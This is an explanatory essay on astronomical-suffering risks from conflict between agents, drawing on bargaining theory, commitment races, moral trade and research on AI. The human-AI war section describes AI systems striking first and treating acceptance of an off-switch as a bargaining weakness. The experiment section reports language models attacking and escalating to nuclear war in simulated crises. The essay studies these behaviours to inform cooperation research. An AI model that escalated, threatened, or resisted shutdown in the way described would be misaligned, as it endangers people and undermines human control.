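# Conflict between agents with different values and the risk of astronomical suffering

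## What suffering risks are and how conflict comes into them

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is the risk of an event that brings about suffering in cosmically significant amounts. The term comes from a small literature, begun around 2011, on how the long-term future could go badly. Most of its scenarios assume that humans or their successors, including artificial intelligences, will control far more energy, space and computing power than anyone does now, and that some of these resources could go into processes that hurt sentient beings. Conflict is one way that could happen. Agents who want different things can trade, fight or make threats, and the damage they can do grows with their power.

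This raises three questions. How could conflict between powerful agents cause suffering on such a scale, when the agents may not want it? Should ethics include norms of fairness and cooperation towards people with other goals, as well as a view of the best outcome? Which precautions could people accept even if they disagree about what a good future would look like?

### The definition and the contrast with existential risk

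The current wording of the definition appears in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor. The Center, a charity that studies worst-case outcomes from advanced AI, was then called the Foundational Research Institute. "Significant" here means significant relative to the expected future suffering that our actions could affect. Without that restriction, even an enormous avoidable catastrophe could look small, because the universe may hold far more suffering that no one can affect.

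An earlier version of the definition required suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". The Center on Long-Term Risk posted a preface to its research agenda in December 2019, and in the discussion under it one reader described a future from 1950s science fiction, in which a slightly more competent humanity settles many planets and makes each of them roughly a copy of Earth. If every planet held as much suffering as Earth does today, the total would be astronomical, but the reader was not convinced that such a future would fall below an acceptable standard. The Center then switched to the relative wording, under which the copies of Earth are an s-risk only if they would add a great deal to the suffering we should expect anyway. Whether a future counts as an s-risk now depends on a forecast, and people's forecasts of the far future differ widely.

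Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, uses a simpler threshold, requiring the suffering to exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude. Factory farming therefore does not qualify, although by 2020 people were killing about 70 billion land animals a year for meat (DiGiovanni, *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*).

Existential risk is the older and better-known idea. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2002 as an adverse outcome that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In a paper for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Althaus and Gloor objected that this puts human extinction and a future full of misery under one heading, although the second would be much worse under many value systems. In their example, a future contains 10³⁵ happy individuals, and an event adds 10²⁵ unhappy ones. There are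 ten billion happy beings for every unhappy one, so civilisation has realised nearly all of its potential and no existential catastrophe has taken place. But the event is an s-risk, because 10²⁵ is more than a million billion times the number of people now alive. Althaus and Gloor accept that potential has been wasted only in the weak sense that the 10²⁵ could have been happy too.

An existential risk also need not be an s-risk. An AI that wipes out humanity, or one that keeps people as pets and stunts their growth without hurting them much, ends or curtails human potential without causing immense suffering. Both examples appear in *Risks of astronomical suffering*, a short reference entry that also mentions a related term, "hyperexistential risk", for fates worse than death on an astronomical scale. Usage is still unsettled. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats s-risks as a special class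 of existential risks, which works where suffering ruins the future as a whole but excludes the case of 10²⁵ among 10³⁵.

### Three routes to such suffering, and where conflict belongs

Baumann sorts s-risks by how they come about. In an *incidental* s-risk, suffering is a by-product of pursuing something else. Factory farming is a smaller-scale example, since buyers want cheap meat and miserable conditions happen to be the cheapest way to supply it. DiGiovanni adds slavery as a precedent. Future versions might involve digital minds that do computational work under terrible conditions, or simulations so detailed that the creatures in them can feel pain. Philosophers disagree about whether digital minds could suffer at all. Much also depends on how hard it would be to design minds that do the same work without suffering. If it is easy, incidental s-risks of this kind look unlikely.

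An *agential* s-risk arises when someone causes the harm on purpose, for instance out of sadism, hatred of an out-group or a desire for retribution. A *natural* s-risk arises without the involvement of a powerful agent. For example, hunger, disease and predation could be common among animals on many planets. If humans carried wildlife to those planets, the result would count as incidental. Baumann considers natural s-risks the least worrying, because astronomers have found no sign of life elsewhere and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on that scale. He describes all his examples as informed guesses, which together might cover only a small fraction of the real possibilities.

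Conflict falls mainly under agential s-risks. The suffering of combatants alone could make a war with advanced technology an s-risk, and war tends to strengthen sadism, tribal hatred and vengefulness. One side might also threaten terrible outcomes to make the other yield. DiGiovanni also classes conflict between AI systems as agential, though suffering need not be a goal in itself for any of the systems. If they fail to reach a compromise, they may cause suffering as a tactic, and all end up worse off than if they had made a deal.

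Conflict can also cause suffering as a by-product. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, describes an AI that plans for war by simulating large numbers of hypothetical battles, in fine detail because coarse simulations would mislead it. If the simulated fighters can suffer, the planning causes suffering even if the war never happens. Conflict can therefore produce more than one type of suffering risk. Keeping sadists out of power is a sensible remedy for one kind of agential risk, but it does little to prevent conflict between two ordinarily decent parties who cannot agree on terms.

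People disagree about how important conflict is among the routes to s-risks. A reviewer for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, commented under the Center on Long-Term Risk's preface that there seemed to be few plausible paths to s-risks, because an AI indifferent to humans has no reason to make them suffer when it could do without them. The reviewer thought conflict and the carrying out of threats were the most plausible exceptions. Another reader objected that suffering could also arise as a by-product. If an intergalactic civilisation spent 0.01 percent of its resources on nature simulations or extremely realistic video games with suffering inhabitants, the total would far exceed all the suffering in Earth's history. The reviewer then narrowed the claim to the largest s-risks, in which someone optimises for suffering on a wide scale. That narrower claim seems right.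 The case for attending to conflict is strongest for the very worst outcomes, and weaker if most future suffering would come from activities that use a small fraction of a vast economy's resources.

Outside the s-risk literature, Phil Torres argued that colonising space would lead to constant and catastrophic wars. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, agrees that s-risks belong in any strategic discussion of the cosmic future, but calls his "Hobbesian" picture of a war of all against all largely flawed. Its greater concern is that such arguments will delay or prevent human flourishing in space.

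### How conflict became a main concern

Brian Tomasik first wrote the essay on future suffering in December 2011 and revised it until 2019. In it, he estimates a probability of about 70 percent that space colonisation would cause more suffering than it reduces, not counting happiness. But he advises people who share this worry against trying to stop colonisation. He argues that whoever keeps developing the technology will eventually hold most of the world's power, so those who want less suffering should let others pursue their spacefaring plans in exchange for stronger safety measures. Related early essays in the Center on Long-Term Risk's collection discuss gains from compromise and reasons to be nice to other value systems. The 2016 paper then named and defined the subject for a wider audience, but it mentioned conflict only briefly, as a setting in which an uncaring faction might extort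 a compassionate one.

Conflict became central with Jesse Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a research agenda for the same organisation. "Transformative" AI means AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The agenda covers failures of cooperation among such systems, or among people who use them, and names three abilities that could change how these parties deal with one another: making credible commitments, modifying themselves or creating successors, and modelling other agents. Its preface called s-risks from conflict "among the most important, tractable, and neglected" of all s-risks. Reducing conflict between powerful AI systems is still the main subject of research in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), and by late 2026 the Center's *Research*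 page also listed a second agenda, on AI that would want to create suffering deliberately. Hammond and colleagues (2025), whose concerns are broader, count conflict in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* as one of three ways in which groups of AI systems can fail, along with miscoordination and collusion.

### Two people who want different futures

An *agent* is anything that has goals and acts on them, such as a person, a state, a company or an AI system. Its *life goal* is what it ultimately wants to achieve or protect. For example, Anna might want a civilisation to spread across the galaxy and fill it with happy lives, while Ben wants above all to prevent extreme suffering and expects such a civilisation to contain a great deal of it. Their life goals are moral ones, but another person's might be to raise a family, and an AI system's might be something no human cares about.

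Anna and Ben disagree because they hold different *axiologies*, theories of which outcomes are better than others. They could agree on every fact about the future and still rank it differently. Anna could even accept Tomasik's 70 percent, because suffering is only one of the things she counts. A *normative exchange rate* makes the difference precise. It is the amount of happiness a person thinks is needed to outweigh a given amount of suffering. Suppose both expect the future to hold 100 units of happiness for every unit of suffering. If Anna's exchange rate is 1 and Ben's is 1,000, Anna will think the future well worth having and Ben will think it worse than nothing. Ben holds a *downside-focused view*, which gives priority to preventing very bad outcomes over creating very good ones. Whether he is right is a separate question, and neither axiology settles how he and Anna may treat each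 other while they disagree.

### The vocabulary of games and bargaining

Game theory describes situations in which each party's result also depends on what the others do. A *payoff* is a number for how good a result is according to a party's own values. Those values can include concern for others. For example, Ben's payoffs rise when strangers suffer less.

In a simple example from DiGiovanni's guide that fits Anna and Ben, one side lobbies governments for space exploration, the other lobbies against it, and their efforts cancel out. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a standard model of such situations. The table below uses Clifton's payoffs for it, with Anna's payoff first in each cell.

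| | Ben holds back | Ben lobbies |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna holds back** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Anna lobbies** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

If Ben holds back, Anna does better by lobbying (0 against −1). If Ben lobbies, she still does better by lobbying (−2 against −3). The same holds for Ben, so both lobby and each ends up with −2, although each would have got −1 if both had held back. Mutual lobbying is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither can gain by changing only their own choice.

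Moving from mutual lobbying to mutual restraint would be a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes at least one party better off and no party worse off. Moving to the outcome where only Anna lobbies would not be one, because Ben's payoff would drop from −2 to −3. The term covers only the parties in the game, so a deal can be a Pareto improvement for Anna and Ben and still be bad for someone else.

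In a *zero-sum* interaction, whatever one side gains the other loses, so no Pareto improvement exists. Two candidates for a single office are roughly in this position. An interaction is *positive-sum* when some outcomes are better for both sides than others. Disputes about values can be positive-sum even when they look zero-sum. Anna does not want the suffering that Ben fears, and Ben may have nothing against the happy lives, so she may have to give up little for safeguards that matter a lot to him.

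DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* uses "bargaining" to mean any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources, from a lawsuit to talks on norms for settling space. Bargaining fails when the parties lock in incompatible demands, such as 50 percent for one and 70 percent for the other. Each then falls back on an outside option, such as walking away or starting a fight, and what each party gets as a result is the *disagreement point*. Suppose Anna and Ben could jointly direct a fund of 100, while a lobbying war would use up 40 and leave each with 30. Both would do better with any split that gives each more than 30, such as 65 to 35 or 40 to 60, so they can both want a deal and still quarrel over which one. If Ben could lower Anna's fallback to 10 without lowering his own, she would have reason to settle for less, which makes threats tempting.

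The last notion is *credible commitment*, which means binding one's future conduct in a way that others have good reason to believe. The usual illustration, which also appears in *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other. In Clifton's version, both drivers get 0 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If they crash, each gets −10. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve. The other driver then has to choose between −1 and −10, and will swerve.

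Commitments can also support cooperation. Anna and Ben could escape their lobbying war if each could bind themselves to hold back on condition that the other did the same, as people do with enforceable contracts. AI systems might do it in new ways, for example by handing decisions to a subagent whose instructions the other side can inspect. But DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes how the same ability could cause a conflict. For example, two AIs might each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of some resource before either has had time to verify what the other has done. The demands then add up to 120 percent, and neither successor can back down.

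## Why agents fight when both would gain from a settlement

Two AI successors that each hold out for 60 percent would both have done better with an even split. Similarly, war destroys lives and wealth, so both sides would have preferred to reach the same division without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what stops them from finding such a settlement beforehand, when they know that fighting will harm them both.

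Wars sometimes happen because leaders are irrational, or because they take the gains while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. Without denying this, Fearon looked for reasons that even rational parties who suffer the losses themselves would fight. Those reasons matter most for very capable AI systems, to which neither of the first two explanations might apply.

### The range of settlements that beat war

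Suppose A and B dispute something worth 100. If they fight, A has a 60 percent chance of winning all of it, and fighting costs each side 15. War is then worth 60 − 15 = 45 to A and 40 − 15 = 25 to B. These payoffs are their disagreement point. Both sides do better than fighting under any split that gives A between 45 and 75, and Fearon calls these splits the *bargaining range*. In general, if A wins with probability p and fighting costs A and B fractions c_A and c_B of the prize, both prefer a split to fighting when A's share is between p − c_A and p + c_B.

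The bargaining range is exactly as wide as the two sides' total losses from war, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. But those losses are measured relative to the stakes, so if both sides care enormously about the prize, the same casualties matter less and the range shrinks. This is worrying in disputes where each side thinks the whole future is at stake.

The result needs only mild assumptions: there is some true chance that A would win, the parties do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and the prize is divisible. A throne is not divisible, and a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne led to the Franco-Prussian War. But parties can usually get around this by adding money or other issues to the deal, or by drawing lots. Powell (2006) concluded that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. Two princes could draw lots for a throne, but only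 a binding promise would stop the loser from fighting afterward.

### Private information

Now suppose B thinks A would win only 20 percent of the time. B expects war to be worth 80 − 15 = 65, so B will concede at most 35. A still expects to win 60 percent of the time and demands at least 45, so no split satisfies both and they fight.

Fearon's explanation for such a war is that each side has *private information* about its strength or willingness to fight, and a reason to misrepresent it. Disagreement alone is not enough. A expects to win with 60 percent probability and B with 80 percent, so at least one of them must be wrong, and both can see that. If they compared what they knew, they would reach a common estimate and the bargaining range would reappear. But B wants A to think B is strong whether or not it is true, because A would then ask for less. A knows this and ignores what B says.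 In Fearon's model, announcements that a state can make without losing anything do not change the risk of war. An expensive step such as mobilising troops is more believable, because a state that did not mean to fight would hesitate to take it, but such steps can themselves cause a war.

Disclosing information can also forfeit an advantage. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. The Russians had no reason to believe a Japanese boast, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, the plan might have failed.

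War can start even when the two sides agree about their strength. Suppose A and B both want something worth 100, and both know that A would win a war 60 percent of the time. War would do A 15 worth of harm whoever wins, but A does not know whether it would do B 15 or only 5. A makes one demand, and if B rejects it, they fight. B will let A have up to 75 if the harm to B would be 15, but only up to 65 if it would be 5. A can demand 65 and be sure of peace. But if A thinks it 80 percent likely that the harm to B would be 15, a demand of 75 is worth 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 45 = 69 on average, where 45 is A's average result from war (60 − 15). A therefore does better on average by demanding 75, despite the 20 percent risk of war.

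### Shifting power and promises that will not hold

Sometimes both sides know everything relevant and still cannot settle, because one of them would later break the deal. The clearest case is a shift in power. Suppose a territory yields 100 a year for ten years. A war again costs each side 15, and the winner takes the whole territory. A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war today and a 90 percent chance from next year on.

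If B fights now, it can expect 40 percent of the total of 1,000, minus the 15 it loses by fighting, or 385. If B waits, A can offer it at most the whole 100 available this year. From next year, A will leave B only as much as B could get by fighting then, which is 10 percent of the remaining 900, minus 15, or 75. Waiting is therefore worth at most 175 to B, so B attacks. Both would do better under a deal that gave B 40 a year throughout, because B would get 400 instead of 385 and A would get 600 instead of 585. But nothing would hold A to that deal once it was stronger.

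In Fearon's account of preventive war, the declining side fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not fear an attack. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war of this general kind.

An advantage in striking first creates a similar problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose A wins 75 percent of the time if it attacks first and 40 percent if B does. If fighting also loses each side the equivalent of 15 percent of the prize, A will keep the peace only for a share of at least 60 percent and B only for at least 45 percent. Those shares add up to 105 percent, so no division can satisfy both. Fearon doubts that many real cases are this extreme. He notes that even in July 1914,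 leaders with extreme views about the value of striking first did not conclude that war was inevitable whatever they agreed. More often, such advantages narrow the range of settlements both sides would accept and make the other obstacles to agreement harder to overcome.

### Incompatible demands and the race to commit first

Fearon assumed that rational parties will coordinate on a good peaceful outcome if one is available. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) dropped that assumption in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a human's). In the series' part on the causes of conflict, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton adds *miscoordination* as a cause, alongside private information and the inability to commit. The main example of miscoordination is two parties making incompatible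 commitments.

It can be reasonable for each party to risk a war. Suppose A and B are equally strong and are dividing something worth 100. War would give each an average of 50, minus 15 in losses, or 35. Each must commit to a demand before seeing the other's, and they fight if the demands add up to more than 100. Demanding 40 is safe if the other side will demand no more than 60. Demanding 60 brings 60 if the other side has demanded 40 or less, and 35 otherwise. The higher demand is therefore better on average whenever the chance that the other side demands 40 or less is above one in five. If both parties think that chance is one in three, both demand 60, and they fight although neither has reasoned badly.

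An agent can avoid a clash by waiting to see the other's demand, but it may then get the smaller share. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that this gives "consequentialists" a reason to commit as early as possible. By this he means agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and do not care how their options came about, even if an opponent's malice is to blame. If B has already locked in a demand for 60, such an agent will take the remaining 40, like the driver who swerves in Chicken. B can foresee this, so it has a reason to commit first, and A has the same reason. Whichever agent wins this race commits when it knows least about the other and has thought least about its own demand. Kokotajlo warned that the results could be disastrous, and that people may create this situation by building AGI and letting it modify itself.

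The argument depends on the slower party giving in. If an agent reliably refuses any deal extracted in this way, nobody gains by racing against it. But two such agents may still disagree about what division is fair, and then each refuses the other's terms. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, suggested that a superintelligence could address this by fixing its own commitment before simulating its opponent, so that the opponent's demands cannot influence it. On 16 April the author reported a potentially fatal flaw and fell back on the smaller claim that the method could keep a small overlap between the two demands from leading to disaster.

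### What better disclosure and commitment could remove

AI systems might become much better than people at proving what they know and at making binding commitments. Distinguishing the causes of conflict matters because these abilities would help with some causes but not others.

| Cause | Why there is no deal | Effect of better disclosure and commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | A side misjudges the other's strength or resolve, and the other cannot or will not prove the truth | Can remove the cause, if disclosure is possible on safe terms |
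| Inability to commit | A good deal exists, but someone would later break it | Can remove the cause, by making the deal binding |
| Miscoordination | The parties bind themselves to demands that do not fit together | Does not remove the cause, and easier commitment can make it worse |

Clifton argues informally that this list is complete for agents that maximise expected utility, apart from a few unlikely cases. In one such case, both agents know of a better equilibrium but still settle on a worse one. The list covers only conflicts that all the parties would rather have avoided, so it leaves out agents that want the conflict itself.

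An agent may withhold private information even when sharing it could prevent a conflict, because disclosure can hurt the party that discloses. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries on the verge of war. Country 1 does not know whether country 2's army is strong. Country 2 could prove it by letting inspectors in, but it also has a weak point in one of two places, and the inspectors would learn which. Suppose country 1 would gain 10 by attacking the right place and lose 20 by attacking the wrong one. A guess would lose 5 on average, so country 1 will not attack either place unless an inspection shows it which is weak. Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out even when its army is strong, and if country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it makes a demand that leads to war.

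The remedy is to make disclosure conditional. Each party hands its decisions to a device, such as a computer program, which reveals the party's secrets only if the other party's device does the same and is bound to carry out the agreed outcome. Otherwise the device reveals nothing and punishes the other party. In the example, country 1 would have to bind itself not to use what the inspectors learned about the weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that, with such devices, every feasible outcome can be an equilibrium, including those in which nothing is wasted, as long as each party expects at least as much as it could secure while the others were punishing it.

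They also showed how ordinary programs could come close to this. Each program simulates the other and cooperates if the other would. To stop the two from simulating each other forever, each program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, which leaves it slightly open to exploitation.

The theorem shows that an efficient outcome is available, but not that the agents will reach it. There are usually many efficient outcomes, and they differ in who gets what. A and B could both adopt perfect devices and still program them for different divisions, leaving them with incompatible demands again.

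### Would sufficiently intelligent agents ever fight?

Very intelligent agents might foresee the waste of fighting and avoid it. Clifton describes how they might let their counterparts inspect copies of them until everyone was satisfied, or jointly build a successor whose goal was to carry out their treaty. If every party had these abilities from the start, two of the three causes in the table would largely disappear.

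However, early AI systems might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can redesign themselves or understand one another's workings. Even a system that could make itself more transparent might fall behind its rivals while it did so. Clifton adds that some limits may be permanent. A whole civilisation's willingness to fight could depend on so many things that others could learn it only through simulations that use a lot of resources.

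An agent may also be unable to verify that the code it was shown controls the other party's behaviour, even if it understands every line. Greater intelligence helps agents inspect code, but it also helps them produce convincing fakes. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge this problem and add that sharing code may reveal secrets that a party wanted to disclose only under certain conditions. They suggest that copies of the agents could inspect one another inside a sealed box and report only the resulting decisions, with the box deleting its contents if a copy tried to pass on anything else. Both parties would then have to trust the box, and two separately trained neural networks might still be unable to read each other's commitments unless their developers had coordinated.

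Partial improvements could even do harm. If agents can make their threats more credible, they may threaten more often. Clifton reports that internal modelling at the Center on Long-Term Risk found cases where this increased the total losses from conflict.

The optimistic claim is plausible for mature agents that can verify each other and have time to talk, but intelligence alone does not guarantee peace. Even mature agents must at some point choose a policy without knowing everyone else's. They can prepare for a clash by agreeing that if their demands are incompatible, they will bargain again under different rules. Safe Pareto improvements, which leave every party better off however they would otherwise have bargained, are one failsafe for such clashes.

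### War between humans and AI

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein uses the bargaining model to ask whether humans and AI systems would fight. He considers systems that can reason strategically and whose goals conflict with ours. He also assumes they have roughly human-level power, since much weaker systems would pose little danger and much stronger ones would not need to bargain. He argues that several conditions that usually help keep the peace would be missing.

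Humans and AI systems may lack a shared estimate of who would win a war, which makes a settlement harder to reach. They have no earlier wars between humans and AI to learn from, and an AI system's score on a multiple-choice test can't be converted into a chance of victory. Goldstein recognises that uncertainty need not produce disagreement, since both sides could be uncertain in the same way. But he expects humans and AI systems to analyse evidence differently, and he thinks many people will be overconfident because they do not regard AI systems as agents.

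The balance of power would also be shifting, perhaps in sudden jumps, as developers used more data and computing power and AI systems helped to improve their successors. Like B in the ten-year example, humans would then have a reason to attack early, and the AI systems might expect this and strike first. Some compromises would themselves shift the balance. An AI system that accepted an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, as would humans who allowed an AI system even limited self-improvement.

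Goldstein also worries that a war between humans and AI systems would be hard to limit once it began. Human enemies have often spared cities or avoided poison gas because each side had something similar to lose. AI systems may have no civilians or territory, and their data centres may stand inside human cities. He models this as a game in which each side gets a payoff of 0.4 from limited war and 0.1 from total war, but a side that expects the other to wage total war does best to do the same. Fearon thought two parties in such a game could easily agree on the better outcome by talking, so this part of the argument is weaker if humans and AI systems can communicate. They would still find it hard to set limits that meant the same to both.

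Based on this diagnosis, Goldstein proposes measuring AI capabilities better, capping their growth, trading with AI systems, and perhaps giving them their own territory, for which he suggests Antarctica. He does not give a numerical probability of war. Given his argument, we cannot simply assume that the habits that keep peace between human states would also keep peace between humans and AI systems.

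### Language models in bargaining and simulated crises

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had pairs of language models, the systems behind chatbots, play a game with the gunslingers' preferences. In each round, both models chose whether to attack. Attacking a peaceful opponent was best, followed by mutual peace, then mutual attack, and being attacked while peaceful was worst. The game ended after any attack or after ten rounds, a limit the models did not know. He ran 320 games with four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 80 in each of four conditions.

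War broke out in 65 percent of the basic games, nearly always in the first round. The rate rose to 81.3 percent with three players and fell to 42.5 percent when two players could send each other non-binding public messages. When the players knew that there would be exactly ten rounds, every game ended in war. The explanation from some models was that attacking is advantageous in the last round, so there is no reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the start.

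Skill at this kind of reasoning did not prevent war. Across all conditions, GPT-5 went to war in 96.3 percent of its games, the smaller GPT-5 Mini in 75 percent, and Anthropic's Sonnet in 32.5 percent. The game offered no way to make a binding agreement, so these results show only how models behave when they cannot solve the commitment problem.

Commercial bargaining went much better. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations in which a buyer knew the likely demand for a product and the seller did not. Nine models reached agreement 98.9 percent of the time, but they took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 for ideally rational players. Under the assumed cost of delay, this used up 21 to 34 percent of the possible gains. Here private information slowed agreement but rarely prevented it. The weakest models also accepted contracts that lost money for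 one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, while the strongest never did. Unlike players in a crisis, however, these buyers and sellers could not attack each other.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model knew it was an accident.

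No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender, and at most they reduced the level of violence. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 actions at the nuclear level. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident pushed an already extreme choice further. Deadlines changed behaviour sharply. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and lost all four it played against other models, but with a deadline it escalated and won six of eight.

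These results are evidence that models can reason their way into escalation, and that calm behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another. They are weak evidence of how often AI systems would escalate in a real crisis. There were few games, and some scenarios included warnings that backing down would set off a chain of defections or that the models' opportunity might never return, which makes the refusal to concede less surprising. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

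## Compromise and moral trade between people with different values

Parties with different values can gain more from a settlement than parties who want the same thing, who mainly avoid the losses from fighting. Each can give up something it cares little about in return for something it cares about a great deal. For example, suppose Anna wants a galaxy full of happy lives and Ben wants above all to prevent extreme suffering. They can make a deal without agreeing about ethics, but they need a way to choose its terms and some reason to trust each other to keep it.

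### Trading without agreeing

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defined moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his first example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce the suffering of farmed animals. Her friend Paul gives 10 percent of his income to fight global poverty and does not think animals matter morally. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat as long as Victoria gives 1 percent of her income to fight poverty. Paul gives up a small convenience and gets several hundred dollars a year for the poor, while Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost. In a *pure* moral trade, both parties think the result is morally better. Ord also counts *mixed* cases, such as a vegetarian paying someone to give up meat.

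People can trade even over an issue that divides them. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one for gun control. The two donations would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give the money to Oxfam instead. Both can prefer this deal even if they are somewhat overconfident about their own side. If each thinks their own campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's, each sees the original pair of donations as worth a net $500 to their own cause. Each would still prefer to send the combined $2,000 to Oxfam if they think a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

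Real examples are rare outside politics, where legislators often trade support for one another's bills. In 2000 and 2004, websites let thousands of American voters offer to swap votes between states, so that a supporter of Ralph Nader in a close state could vote for the Democrat while a Democrat in a safe state voted for Nader. A site for cancelling out opposing donations to the two main parties launched before the 2012 election but closed before any swaps took place, probably because of unresolved legal questions.

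Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, applied the same idea to groups competing for control of the whole future. A compromise is a settlement that each group expects to be better than a winner-takes-all fight. He imagined deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to remove the suffering in them. The welfarists might remove 60 percent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists value least, and keep some of every species. Each side might then get 60 percent of what it wants for certain, instead of an even chance of getting everything or nothing.

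Such a deal changes what people do without requiring them to change their values. Paul still thinks animals do not matter, and Tomasik stresses that compromise makes sense even for people who give the other side's goals no weight. Persuasion, by contrast, changes what someone wants. It can benefit both sides if the listener welcomes good arguments, but people often have reason to protect their present values. Gandhi, for example, would have refused a pill that made him want to kill, because he knew he would then kill people.

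### Choosing between settlements

Suppose Anna's group and Ben's group each have an even chance of winning control of the future. Each scores its own control as 100 and the other group's control as 0, so each expects 50 from the contest. They could instead settle space together under strict safeguards against suffering. Ben's group values that future at 80, because the safeguards prevent most of what it fears. Anna's group values it at 90, because the safeguards take away little of the happiness it wants. The groups could also choose looser or stricter safeguards.

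| Settlement | Ben's group | Anna's group | Product of gains over 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser safeguards | 70 | 95 | 20 × 45 = 900 |
| Strict safeguards | 80 | 90 | 30 × 40 = 1,200 |
| Stricter safeguards | 90 | 75 | 40 × 25 = 1,000 |

Both groups prefer every settlement in the table to the contest, but they disagree about which is best. The *Nash bargaining solution*, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, is the settlement with the largest product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. In this example, that settlement is the strict safeguards.

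Multiplying the scores avoids a problem with adding them. Each group's scores compare outcomes only for that group, and nothing fixes how many of Ben's points equal one of Anna's. With the scores in the table, the strict safeguards have the highest sum, at 170. If Ben's group doubled all its scores, the stricter safeguards would overtake them, by 255 to 250, even though nobody's preferences had changed. The products would all double, so their order would stay the same. Nash proved that, when parties can also choose by lottery, only his rule is unaffected by such changes of scale, treats the parties symmetrically, leaves no mutual gain unused and selects the same option when a rejected one is removed. Other rules rest on different conditions, so the groups could still argue about which rule to use.

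### When the gains are large and when they vanish

The 80 and 90 in the example add up to far more than 100 because the two groups' aims are partly compatible. In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill describe several sources of such compatibility. One group might want rocky planets to live on while another wants to preserve beautiful regions of space. Some people might care most about our own solar system, while others might be just as happy with distant galaxies. Groups may also differ in how soon they want their resources or how much risk they will accept.

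Gains can be very large when these differences are complementary. Suppose most people want a comfortable, familiar kind of utopia, and a minority wants as much happiness as possible, no matter where. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. If one group values only bliss and another mainly values wisdom, they could also jointly create beings who are both blissful and wise. Moorhouse and MacAskill call views *resource-compatible* when the same resources can almost fully satisfy both.

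The gains disappear when each side wants as much as possible of something different and both things require the same resources. In Tomasik's example, one agent wants only paperclips and another wants only staples. If the paperclip maximiser has a two-thirds chance of winning a contest, it can expect two-thirds of the possible paperclips, the same as it would get from a guaranteed two-thirds of the resources. Dividing the resources peacefully then avoids the losses from fighting but brings no other gain. If someone invents a staple that can hold paperclips inside it, there is again a good that both agents value, and both can gain.

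Some agents would refuse an equal split of resources even if making the split used up none of them. Suppose an agent thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. With half of all matter, the agent could achieve only a quarter of the maximum value, so it would prefer a 50% chance of getting all of it. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

Superficially similar values can make trade harder. Two groups that both prize worship but serve different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Forethought's essay also warns that competing, open-ended desires may become more common as people get richer. Once people have met the desires that take only modest resources, they may still want ever more galaxies, whether to benefit others or to keep as collector's items.

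Ben's view is easier to accommodate than most in one respect, because preventing suffering does not require most of the universe's resources, as filling it with happiness would. Tomasik expects people with this aim to want some computing power to work out how to reduce suffering, but not vast amounts. Anna's group could therefore keep nearly all the stars, provided it used them without causing suffering.

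### Trust, fallbacks and honest reporting

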